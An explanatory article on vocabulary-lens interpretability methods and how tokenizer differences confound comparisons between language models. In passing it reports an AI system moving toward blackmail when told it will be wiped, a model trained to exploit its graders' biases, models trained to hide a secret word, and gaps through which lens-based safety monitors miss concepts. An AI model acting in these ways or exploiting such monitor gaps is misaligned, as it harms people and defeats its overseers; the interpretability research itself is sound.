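# Tokenizer and vocabulary confounds in logit-lens comparisons of language models

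## How a vocabulary lens works and where the tokenizer enters

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, processes them through dozens of layers, and turns the last list back into text. Humans can't read the intermediate lists directly. The logit lens scores an intermediate list against the model's own vocabulary, as if the computation had ended at that point, and produces a ranking of words and pieces of words. Later methods change how the scores are computed but still produce this kind of ranking.

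Researchers use these lists to argue about what a model represents before it answers, how deep in the network a representation forms, and how one model differs from another. Comparisons between models need particular care because the vocabulary is not a neutral set of concepts. A separate program, the tokenizer, fixes the vocabulary before training begins, and developers build different tokenizers. Two models can therefore produce different lists for reasons unrelated to how they handle a question.

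### Tokens and vocabularies

A *tokenizer* splits text into *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes. Its *vocabulary* is the list of all the tokens it can produce, each a string with an integer ID. The model uses the ID to look up a vector, then computes with that vector instead of the token's letters.

Most vocabularies are based on frequency counts. The most common method is byte pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression to split words. It starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary. Common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces, with the cutoff depending on the training text and the number of merges. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues point out in *TokSuite*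 (2025) that a tokenizer built from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to give the typo its own entry than one built from edited prose.

A tokenizer's vocabulary also depends on rules that split text before frequencies are counted. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits contractions at the apostrophe, so "we'll" can't become one token however common it is, and the model always receives "we" and "'ll". The tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model, doesn't make this split and can store "we'll" as one token. Most tokenizers in common use can't store "New York" as one token because their rules forbid merges across the space.

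In many tokenizers, the space before a word is part of the token. If an underscore stands for that space, `_red` is the word in the middle of a sentence, while `red` is the same three letters at the start of a text or inside a longer word. The two are separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) plots such pairs from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and `_red` and `red` land on opposite branches, as do `_house` and `house`. A vocabulary may also allow several ways to split one word into tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer encodes "table" as the single token `_table`, but `_ta` followed by `ble` also spells it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) fed models such artificial splits to find out whether and how the early layers put the word back together.

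### From a hidden state to a ranked list

At each layer, a model holds a vector called the *hidden state* for each token in the text. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers. Each layer adds something to the state it receives and passes the sum on. After the final layer, the model normalizes the state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, or 50,257 rows in GPT-2. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row and the normalized state, meaning the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The softmax function then turns the logits into the model's prediction for the next token, a set of probabilities that sum to one.

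The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried that last step early. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This amounts to pretending that all the remaining layers add nothing.

An invented example with a two-number state and a four-token vocabulary shows the whole procedure. The state is (7, 1), and the normalization divides it by its root mean square. The squares are 49 and 1, and their mean is 25, so the root mean square is 5 and the normalized state is (1.4, 0.2).

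| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_red` | (1, 0.5) | 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.45 |
| `red` | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.37 |
| `_blue` | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.12 |
| `_the` | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6 | 0.06 |

The exponentials of the four scores are 4.48, 3.67, 1.22 and 0.55. They sum to 9.92, and dividing each by the sum gives the last column. The lens has computed only four dot products. Most people would conclude from them that the state is about red, which is a sensible guess, but it is the reader's interpretation.

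In GPT-2, the early layers give noise or crude guesses, and later layers give better ones. After "model with 175", a middle layer ranks "million" first and the final layer ranks a comma first, but the actual text continues with "billion". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout shows "oreceptor" and, in later layers, the correct "oregressive". Neither is a word, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive" and the lens can only show tokens from the vocabulary.

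nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" as a caveat: the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". The same post explains how it could fail altogether. Because each layer adds to a running sum, the layers tend to stay in the same coordinates, and so a matrix meant for the last layer makes sense of earlier ones. One can imagine a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer. All the information would still be there, and the readout would be gibberish.

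### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and the smallest version of Meta's OPT, the logit lens's top token is often just the input token in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favours certain vocabulary items regardless of the text. Its average distribution over tokens differs from the model's own average distribution by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by less than a hundredth of a bit.

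Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, puts a learned map in front of the old formula:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{logit lens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own square matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, trained to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution, on average over a body of text. The unembedding matrix stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues report that learning a new unembedding matrix for every layer takes considerably more training and often gives worse predictions.

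Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, object to the training target. A map that learns to match the output learns to guess the output, and may skip the steps on the way there. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, rests on cause and effect instead. Nudge the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly: how do the final states move, at that position and at every later one? The Jacobian matrix of partial derivatives holds the answer for small nudges. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

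$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and $t'$ runs over the position $t$ itself and all later ones. The lens multiplies the state by this matrix and then proceeds as before:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix leaves the state unchanged and gives back the logit lens. The three methods therefore differ in what they do to the state before normalization, but all use the same $W_U$ at the end. Suppose the fitted map in the invented example swaps the two coordinates. The state becomes (1, 7), its normalized form becomes (0.2, 1.4), and the scores for the four tokens, in the order of the table, become 0.9, −0.5, 1.4 and 0.6. `_blue` now ranks first, with a probability of 0.45. The map can change the ranking in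 this way, but no map could add "crimson" to it, because "crimson" is not one of the four tokens.

The three lenses agree closely in a model's last several layers but differ in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the prompt requires an unstated intermediate step. The J-lens reads out "color", then "Mars", then "red", the answer. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% onward. Each lens therefore gives a different depth at which the model arrives at "red", even though the model and tokenizer are the same.

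Researchers disagree about what the averaging in the J-lens selects. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would be exactly the best linear predictor of the average present and future final state. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reply that hidden states are known not to be Gaussian. They argue that the average keeps directions whose effects are large, persist over the following tokens, and stay the same across contexts, and that it cancels directions whose effects depend on context. If they are right, a J-lens readout favours stable topics over effects specific to the current sentence. The readout also depends on the texts used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that English and Chinese fits can rank different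 tokens first for the same hidden state.

### Readouts and claims about computation

The simplest conclusion to draw from a readout is that a concept is present. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the top tokens are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", and the analyst infers that the state encodes breakfast. Gurnee and colleagues reason the same way in a higher-stakes case, where they find "reward" and "bias" in the readouts of a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it.

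Many claims based on lens readouts are about depth. For example, researchers have argued that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce another language, and that false examples in a prompt disrupt a model's predictions only after a critical layer. Researchers can also compare models by saying that one holds a concept earlier or more strongly than another, meaning that the concept's token reaches a high rank at a lower layer or gets a higher score. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies both the logit lens and the J-lens to Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models to test whether an agent that gives way to a majority still represents the premise it started from.

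These claims about computation go beyond a readout, which establishes only that certain rows of $W_U$ line up with a certain state after a certain map. They also require that the model uses what the tokens name. Rai and colleagues warn that lens explanations are correlational for this reason. Gurnee and colleagues concede that a lens can surface a concept without finding the direction the model computes with, so they also intervene on the model. On multi-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the middle step disturbed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either of the other two lenses. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), finds that the logit lens and the tuned lens are largely not useful for intervention. That seems a little harsh on the tuned lens, because Belrose and colleagues found in ablations that the directions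 with the most influence on their lens's output tended to influence the model's output as well.

Concluding that a concept is absent from a hidden state is no safer than concluding that it is present. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that a handful of J-lens vectors can reconstruct at most 10% of a hidden state's variance. Most of the state therefore has no short description in vocabulary tokens, and a concept that doesn't appear in the lens output may be in that remainder.

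### Where the tokenizer can produce the result by itself

Removing both `_red` and `red` from the vocabulary leaves the invented state (7, 1) unchanged, but the readout then puts `_blue` first, with a probability of 0.69, because no row for red remains. Real vocabularies also lack single tokens for many words. Busigin and Pinter drew on English word lists, the longest with about 333,000 entries, and their pool of single-token words for Llama 2-7B came to 8,933. Gurnee and colleagues list the restriction to single tokens as a limitation of the J-lens, which has no vector for "blackmail" because Claude's tokenizer splits the word. An analyst can use fragments instead. *Silent Dissent* scores an entity by the first token of each main word in its name and keeps the best rank. But that first token may be the whole word in one model family and a two-letter fragment in another, and the fragment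 also begins many other words.

Removing only `red` from the vocabulary eliminates a competitor and raises the probability of `_red` from 0.45 to 0.72. Adding the probabilities of the two spellings in the full vocabulary gives 0.82, which doesn't match either. Capitalization creates duplicates as well as spaces do. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) treats such duplicates as a known problem and cites earlier work in which capitalized and uncapitalized forms of a word receive unrelated representations. A concept with several entries can therefore look weaker than it is when only one entry is measured, or stronger when all of them are added up.

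If one model has the full vocabulary and another has the shortened one, the two effects appear as a difference between the models, even if their hidden states are identical at every layer. An analyst who counts a concept as present once its main token's probability passes 0.5 would find red in the second model but not in the first. If the hidden states in both models moved gradually towards red from layer to layer, the same analyst would report that red appears at an earlier layer in the second model.

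How much vocabularies differ depends on which models are compared. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the overlap between the vocabularies of ten tokenizers and found that they fall into clusters. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 vocabularies are both built on the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they share many tokens. The multilingual vocabularies overlap much less with the rest. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compares nineteen models on the strings that all their tokenizers share. Adding a single model with a 30,000-entry non-Latin vocabulary cut the number of shared strings from 3,471 to 152. The paper acknowledges that model family and tokenizer still vary together in its sample, so an effect of one could be mistaken for an effect of the other.

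A tokenizer also shapes the model trained with it, so it can cause real differences between models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data mixture and starting values, and the models performed noticeably differently on standard tests. Since only the tokenizer varied, they could attribute the gap to tokenization. A comparison of Qwen 3 with Llama 3 has no such control, because the training data, length of training and architecture differ too.

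## Checking whether a concept has a token of its own

An analyst who wants to know whether a model represents a concept such as blackmail or Hawaii should check the tokenizer before examining the hidden states. The check takes seconds. The analyst runs each concept's name through every tokenizer in the comparison and, for each tokenizer, sorts the concepts into three groups: those whose name is a single token, those whose name is split into several tokens, and those with no settled name.

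The table sorts seven concepts. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) documents the Llama 2 splits. The Claude entries come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the GPT-2 split appeared in nostalgebraist's readouts.

| Concept | Text entered | Tokenizer | Tokens | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
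| Fish | fish | Llama 2 | `_fish` | one token |
| Hawaii | Hawaii | Llama 2 | `_Hawai`, `i` | several |
| Hawaii | hawaii | Llama 2 | `_ha`, `w`, `ai`, `i` | several |
| Autoregression | autoregressive | GPT-2 | `aut`, `oregressive` | several |
| Spider | spider | Claude | `spider` | one token |
| Blackmail | blackmail | Claude | `black` and a remainder | several |
| Prompt injection | prompt injection | Claude | `prompt`, `injection` | several |
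| Being in a test | none | any | none | no settled name |

The two rows for Hawaii differ only in a capital letter, but the lower-case form takes twice as many tokens. A tokenizer splits strings, so the analyst has to enter the form that would occur in the text.

Typing a word into the tokenizer can't settle the last row, because the concept has several candidate words and each needs its own check. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs that a model recognized a test scenario as a test, and found them in words such as "fake" and "fictional". Those are reasonable choices, but another researcher might have chosen "staged" or "evaluation".

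A real comparison needs every name in every tokenizer, and the results can differ a great deal. Busigin and Pinter ran one list of 338,850 English words through the tokenizers of twelve models. GPT-2's tokenizer kept 7,521 of them whole, Pythia's 8,651 and Gemma 2's 28,006. Those are small shares, between 2% and 8%, because the list contains a great many rare words. Lower-casing everything also put names such as Hawaii at a disadvantage. The ratio matters more here: Gemma 2 has a single token for nearly four times as many of these words as GPT-2. (The count for BLOOM is exactly the same as the one for Llama 2, which is odd for two unrelated tokenizers and may be a slip.)

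### Why a split name matters

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, none of which means north or east. Suppose the model still has a single direction in its hidden state for "northeastern", which it uses just as it uses the direction for "fish". The unembedding matrix has no row for that direction. If the model is about to write the word, the lens can at best rank `_n` first, because that is the token the model would write next. The readout would then correctly predict the output but be nearly useless for identifying the concept.

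Evidence from several groups suggests that models do have such directions. They appear to combine the fragments of a word into one representation in their early layers, a process called *detokenization*. If models worked only with fragments, a list of fragments would be a fair description of a hidden state, and the missing row would matter little.

### How a model puts a word back together

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, illustrate the process with "unhappiness", which the tokenizer splits into `un`, `h` and `appiness`. The model looks up a vector for each token, and the vector for `appiness` initially contains nothing about the other two. In the first few layers, *attention*, the operation that moves information from earlier positions to later ones, brings information about `un` and `h` to the position of `appiness`. The fragments have to be combined there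 because these models read from left to right, and no earlier position has access to all three. The *feed-forward layers*, also called MLPs, work on each position separately. They turn the mixture into a vector for the whole word and add it to the hidden state. Over the next layers, this vector comes to dominate the state, and the traces of the fragments fade. In later layers, the state shifts towards a prediction of the next token.

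Feucht and colleagues measured the fading with linear probes, simple classifiers that they trained on 428,000 tokens of text. Each probe used the hidden state at one position to predict the token there, the next token, or one of the three before it. They tested the probes on factual prompts that the models answered correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. On the last token of a prompt's subject, such as `_Wars` in "Star Wars", the probes rapidly lost the ability to recover either that token or the ones before it. The same loss occurred on the last tokens of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles, but not on other tokens. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still recover the preceding token almost perfectly.

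This "token erasure" is indirect evidence, because it suggests that something has replaced the fragments but doesn't identify the replacement. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in another form. Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score and used it to search text for sequences that a model treats as units. On the Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 45% were multi-token words or named entities, but the search missed about 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, they recovered about 900 sequences, of which only 5% were multi-token words or named entities. Many of the others were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists". Feucht and colleagues explain the difference by vocabulary size. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times the size of Llama 2's, so fewer ordinary words need to be reassembled from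 fragments. The longer expressions in Llama 3's list therefore may not mean that it relies more on phrases than Llama 2 does.

To look for the whole word directly, Kaplan and colleagues first took 10,000 real words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits and made an equal number of non-words by shuffling the fragments. A classifier that compared last-token states in Llama2-7B with their nearest neighbours told the two groups apart with up to 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It reached only 61% on the next-to-last token, so the result depends on the word being complete and not just on familiar combinations of fragments.

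They then tried to recover the words from the hidden states. A multi-token word has no vocabulary entry to compare with a state, so they used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt so that the model's output describes it. The prompt was an instruction to repeat a word twice, with the state of the last fragment in place of the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B produced the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as an input. Most words became readable after three to five layers, and some took as many as fifteen, but 22.6% of the multi-token words were not readable at any layer.

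Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's internal lexicon may not include these words, but the method could also be at fault. It requires the model to process a vector from the middle of the network as if it had come from the input, so a word that the model represents well but in some other format would fail the test. The 22.6% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of words in that sample that the model fails to assemble.

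Their next experiment tested whether the model needs the assembled word. They split single-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then deleted only the feed-forward updates that carried the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. In a second version, they split the names of countries and asked the model for the capitals. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they deleted the updates that carried the country's name, but only to 74% when they deleted updates at random, so the model was evidently using the whole word to answer.

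To identify the *current* word, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the unembedding matrix in the logit lens with the matrix of input vectors. An ordinary logit lens at `appiness` ranks candidates for the token that follows "unhappiness", so it might well leave out the word itself even if the vocabulary had a token for it.

### Which part of the model does the work

Busigin and Pinter separated the roles of attention and the MLP by *activation patching*, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. They split words artificially and scored each split by how closely the state at the last fragment, late in the network, matched the state for the intact word, with 1 being a perfect match. Llama 2 scored 0.91 for `_po` plus `or` but 0.48 for `_err` plus `or`.

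The two splits end in the same fragment, so the difference must come from the first. Over 6,409 pairs of this kind, copying the attention output at layer 1 from the successful run into the failed one moved the result 53% of the way to the successful run's word. For example, the result for `_err` plus `or` moved toward "poor". Another 6,254 pairs share the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", both with `fo` split off. In these pairs the attention output was already nearly identical between runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments, and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment.

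The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models, which came from eight families, but at different depths. Llama 2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and GPT-J represent a token's position by rotating vectors, which makes the distance between two tokens easy to compute. They completed most of their processing of two-fragment words within one to three layers. GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, which learn a separate vector for each position in the text, took five to ten layers. The gap was wider for longer words. With four fragments, Gemma-2-2B reached the same point at layer 5 and GPT-2 XL at layer 17. The number of fragments and the position scheme alone are therefore likely to cause some difference between two families in the layer at which a concept first appears.

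The two groups disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as a lookup that retrieves a stored word. Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up and down, saw the match with the intact word change smoothly, and concluded that the MLP composes the word continuously rather than looking it up. This argument seems weak, because scaling a vector returned by a lookup would also change the match smoothly. The dispute matters little to a lens user, since the result is a whole-word vector either way.

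A more serious limit is that Busigin and Pinter studied only single-token words that they split on purpose, because they needed the intact word's state as a reference. Rare words, technical terms and many proper names, which are the words that give lens users trouble, have no such reference, and the paper leaves open whether they go through the same two stages. The erasure and Patchscopes results do cover natural splits, but neither set has an independent reference, and the erasure results come only from Llama models. Together, these results make it likely that a model has a single representation for most familiar multi-token words, but not that it has one for every name an analyst might care about.

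Detokenization also determines which token position to read. At `_n`, the model hasn't yet received the fragments that identify the word as "northeastern", so the analyst should read at the last fragment or later. When comparing two models, the analyst should align them by the end of the word, because the same word may occupy one position in one model and four in the other.

### What the J-lens can't show

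Detokenization is mostly over by the depth at which the J-lens becomes readable. Gurnee and colleagues find the lens's readouts noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and Busigin and Pinter place detokenization in the first 6% to 30% of layers. The lens is therefore applied to words that the model has already assembled from their tokens, and many of these words have no single token in the vocabulary.

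Gurnee and colleagues concede that the single-token limit affects phrases as well as words. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text the model reads) appears in a readout as separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Some abstract concepts may be even harder to recognize, because they may be spread thinly over many tokens even if the model represents them along one direction.

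They also tested how the J-lens's success depends on the length of a concept's name, using 126 questions, each with an unstated middle step whose name was one to four tokens long. The J-lens often placed single-token names among its top ten entries, but its success fell sharply as the names grew longer, and averaging the scores of a word's fragments didn't help. A second lens, which assigns a direction to each whole word, performed about equally well at every length, so the model did represent the concepts with long names, and the J-lens's decline wasn't simply due to those concepts being rarer and harder for the model.

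The single-token limit may also explain some of their failed interventions. They took prompts about a concept such as France (its capital, language or continent) and swapped the J-lens direction for France with the one for China across a band of layers. If later layers use that direction, the model should answer as if the question had been about China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed more often when the original concept's direction had been only weakly active beforehand. Activity was strongest for countries and weakest for number words.

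Gurnee and colleagues expect that part of the failure comes from working representations that don't match any single token's direction. The problem can't simply be missing tokens, because this kind of exchange needs a J-lens direction for both concepts, and only concepts with tokens have one. If this explanation is right, having a token makes it possible for a concept to appear in a readout but doesn't guarantee that it will.

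This limit matters for safety auditing. A J-lens readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could run it over many transcripts and flag those where words such as "leverage" or "manipulation" appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as an addition to other auditing tools, but they do not claim that every sophisticated plan must show up in it. A plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly, even if the model represents it. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic may not show up clearly either, because practised computations can bypass the directions that the lens reads.

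A developer can at least measure the vocabulary gap in advance by listing the concepts a monitor has to catch and running them through the tokenizer. Each model family needs its own check. A monitor that watches for `blackmail` could work on a model whose tokenizer stores the word whole but never raise an alarm on Claude, and the developer could mistake the lack of alarms for good behaviour.

### Three causes of an empty readout

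If a concept doesn't appear in the readout, it may be absent from the hidden state, it may be present but have no token, or it may be present and have a token but lie along a different direction from the one the lens assigns to that token. All three cases produce the same readout, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

| Cause | Name in the tokenizer | Probe trained on examples | Changing the state along the probe's direction |
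|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | one token or several | finds nothing | no relevant effect |
| Present without a token | several, or no settled name | finds the concept | changes the output, if the model uses the concept |
| Present but misaligned | one token | finds the concept | changes the output, while the token's own direction has little effect |

Claude, for example, has no single token for "photosynthesis". On a question that requires the concept as a middle step, the closest the J-lens comes is the fragment `phot`, while the lens with whole-word directions ranks "photosynthesis" near the top. Since the second lens found the concept in the same model on the same question, the J-lens's failure to show the whole word can't be explained by the concept being absent.

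Gurnee and colleagues found a good example of misalignment when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with line breaks at a regular width. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have kept some measure of their length. Yet no number appeared in the readouts at any position in the prompt, and swapping every J-lens direction for a count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. Eleven passages gave the same pattern. The vocabulary contained tokens for these numbers in both tasks, but an analyst who had seen only the readouts from the first would have concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length.

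The number words in the France experiment are less clear. The model may compute with small integers somewhere that the J-lens directions don't cover, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match their tokens. Gurnee and colleagues don't determine which. In either case, a number's absence from the J-lens output doesn't show that the model isn't using it.

A probe can help with both kinds of hidden presence if its training examples express the concept in varied ways. Otherwise it may learn to detect a word in the prompt. A successful probe shows that the information is in the state, but not that the model uses it, so the last column of the table needs an intervention. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each unstated middle step without using the lens. They averaged the states from prompts that hint at the same concept through different clues, then subtracted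 the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into the part that a few J-lens vectors could reconstruct, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the reconstructed part for that of another concept changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but only 6% when they held the concept's J-lens directions at their original values.

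This result limits how much misalignment can explain. When a question requires a step of explicit reasoning, most of what drives the answer seems to pass through directions that the J-lens can read, at least in Claude and for concepts that have tokens. Misalignment more plausibly explains an empty readout when the task is routine, such as continuing a wrapped line.

Absence is the hardest of the three to establish, because every test for the concept has to fail. Those failures are evidence of absence only if the same probe and intervention succeed on other prompts where the concept certainly plays a part. Even then, the conclusion holds only for the layers and positions tested. A model that seems to lack a concept at one token may represent it at the next, or may bring it into the readable part of the state only when a question requires it.

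### Mistaking a fragment for a concept

The opposite error is to find a concept that isn't there. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a transcript in which an AI system learns that a company plans to wipe it and that an executive is having an affair. The top entries at one position were the fragments `black` and `ext`. Someone who knows the transcript will read `black` as the start of "blackmail", and the whole-word lens at the same position confirms it. But the row for `black` is the same whether the model is about to write "blackmail", "blackboard" or "black coffee", so an analyst can't tell these apart by the score and, without the transcript, would probably have recorded a colour.

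Other fragments mislead in other ways. Llama 2 splits "patrolling" into `pat` and `rolling`, which both look like complete words with unrelated meanings, and "salmon" ends in the fragment `mon`. A fragment such as `phot` is safer because it is plainly incomplete and unlikely to be mistaken for a concept.

Models can make a similar mistake. In Llama 2, Busigin and Pinter found that the split `_advance` plus `d` led to predictions such as "raft" and "iet", as if the final `d` were the beginning of "draft" or "diet". The top prediction for the next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time among the splits that the model reassembled best, and 24% of the time among the worst fifth. A strange readout just after a split word may therefore reflect the model's failure to recognize the word, in which case a better lens wouldn't remove it.

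Intervening on the directions for fragments also works poorly. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answers "Russian". Gurnee and colleagues changed the answer to "German" by swapping a direction representing the whole name Tchaikovsky with one representing Beethoven, but swapping the J-lens directions for the fragments `tch` and `beeth` did not change it. If intervening on a fragment's direction has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

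In a comparison between model families, the error can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose two hypothetical models both represent blackmail at 200 of 1,000 positions in a set of blackmail transcripts. The first has a token for the whole word, which reaches the top ten at those 200 positions. The second has only `black`, which reaches the top ten at the same 200 positions and at 50 others where the text is about dark suits or coffee. The second model therefore appears to represent blackmail 25% more often. Running both models on 1,000 positions of similar office correspondence with no blackmail in it would reveal the error, because the first would score 0 and the second about 50. Subtracting these baselines gives 200 for each, provided that dark suits and coffee are equally common in both sets of text.

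## Reading concepts that span several tokens

When a concept has no token of its own, an analyst has to score something else in its place. The tokens that make up its name are the easiest substitute because they already have rows in the unembedding matrix. Every other option needs a direction or a description for the whole phrase, which can take anywhere from a few minutes of computing to thousands of hours to produce.

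### Scoring the fragments

Scoring the first fragment requires no computation beyond the readout. Its typical error is to give every phrase that begins with the same fragment the same score, as happened with `black` in the blackmail transcript. Averaging the directions of all the fragments uses more of the name but ignores their order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that an average gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

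One experiment tested how well fragments identify a word. It used 500 words that are single tokens in all five models studied, such as "airport", and split each one in two. The J-lens direction of the intact word served as the correct answer. The first fragment alone identified the correct word among the 500 in 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. The average of both fragments did so in 23% to 67% of cases. In Gemma-3-12B, the average did worse than the first fragment alone, probably because the second half of a split word often means something unrelated.

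*The Frame Representation Hypothesis* preserves token order by representing a word as a frame, an ordered sequence of vectors, so "black hole" and "hole black" have different representations. It represents a concept as the average of the frames of words that share it. The paper uses frames mainly to steer text generation. A hidden state is a single vector, so a lens user would still need a rule for comparing it with a frame.

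### Phrase lists and trained phrase models

Gurnee and colleagues extended the J-lens to longer names in two ways, which Gong and colleagues describe and compare with a method of their own. *Template Lens* prepares a direction for every phrase on a fixed list. For each phrase $C$, the analyst generates 200 ordinary sentence openings that lead naturally to the phrase without mentioning it, runs the model on them, and averages the hidden states at the last token. Subtracting the average over all phrases leaves the shift that goes with this one:

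$$t_C = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the phrase's average, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot in every context, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.

Template Lens can't show a phrase that is missing from its list, however clearly the hidden state represents it. Gong and colleagues ranked 87,157 phrases from WordNet, a lexical database, by how common they are. The top 12,800, the size of the original list, covered only 10.8% of the concepts in their test questions. They tripled the list to give the method a better chance, and coverage rose to 25.7%.

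*Oracle Lens* doesn't need a fixed list, but it requires a lot of training. One model learns to turn a phrase into a direction. The analyst uses it to build a dictionary of phrase directions, then breaks down hidden states into entries from that dictionary. A second model, the oracle, trains on these breakdowns to write phrases for a given hidden state. The public version covers one layer of one model, and each further layer needs its own training. The oracle could also learn to reproduce mistakes in the breakdowns.

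### Descriptions in free text

Patchscopes, which Kaplan and colleagues used to recover split words, can also turn an inserted hidden state into a description of any length. SelfIE works in much the same way. Neither method needs much preparation, but the description also reflects word associations learned by the model that generates it. Gong and colleagues cite *Faithful-Patchscopes*, which found that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted state. The description may then be a fluent phrase that the state never contained.

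A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) adds a check on the description by training one model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the state from that description. A poor description makes the state harder to rebuild, so training favours text that preserves information.

Gurnee and colleagues compared NLA descriptions with lists of J-lens tokens in an auditing exercise. An automated investigator used one or the other to judge 18 claims about a model's internal states in six transcripts, and it did about equally well with either on four of the transcripts. On another, in which the model answers an English message in Russian, the investigator scored 9.9 out of 10 with the NLA descriptions and 6.0 with the J-lens. This was partly because no Russian-related tokens appeared in the J-lens until the user mentioned vodka, while the NLA descriptions described the user as Russian from the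 start. But the answer key came from earlier NLA findings, so the exercise can't establish whether the J-lens missed something or the NLA descriptions added it.

Free-text readers can also fail to mention information that the hidden states contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. In one set of copies, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of trials. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

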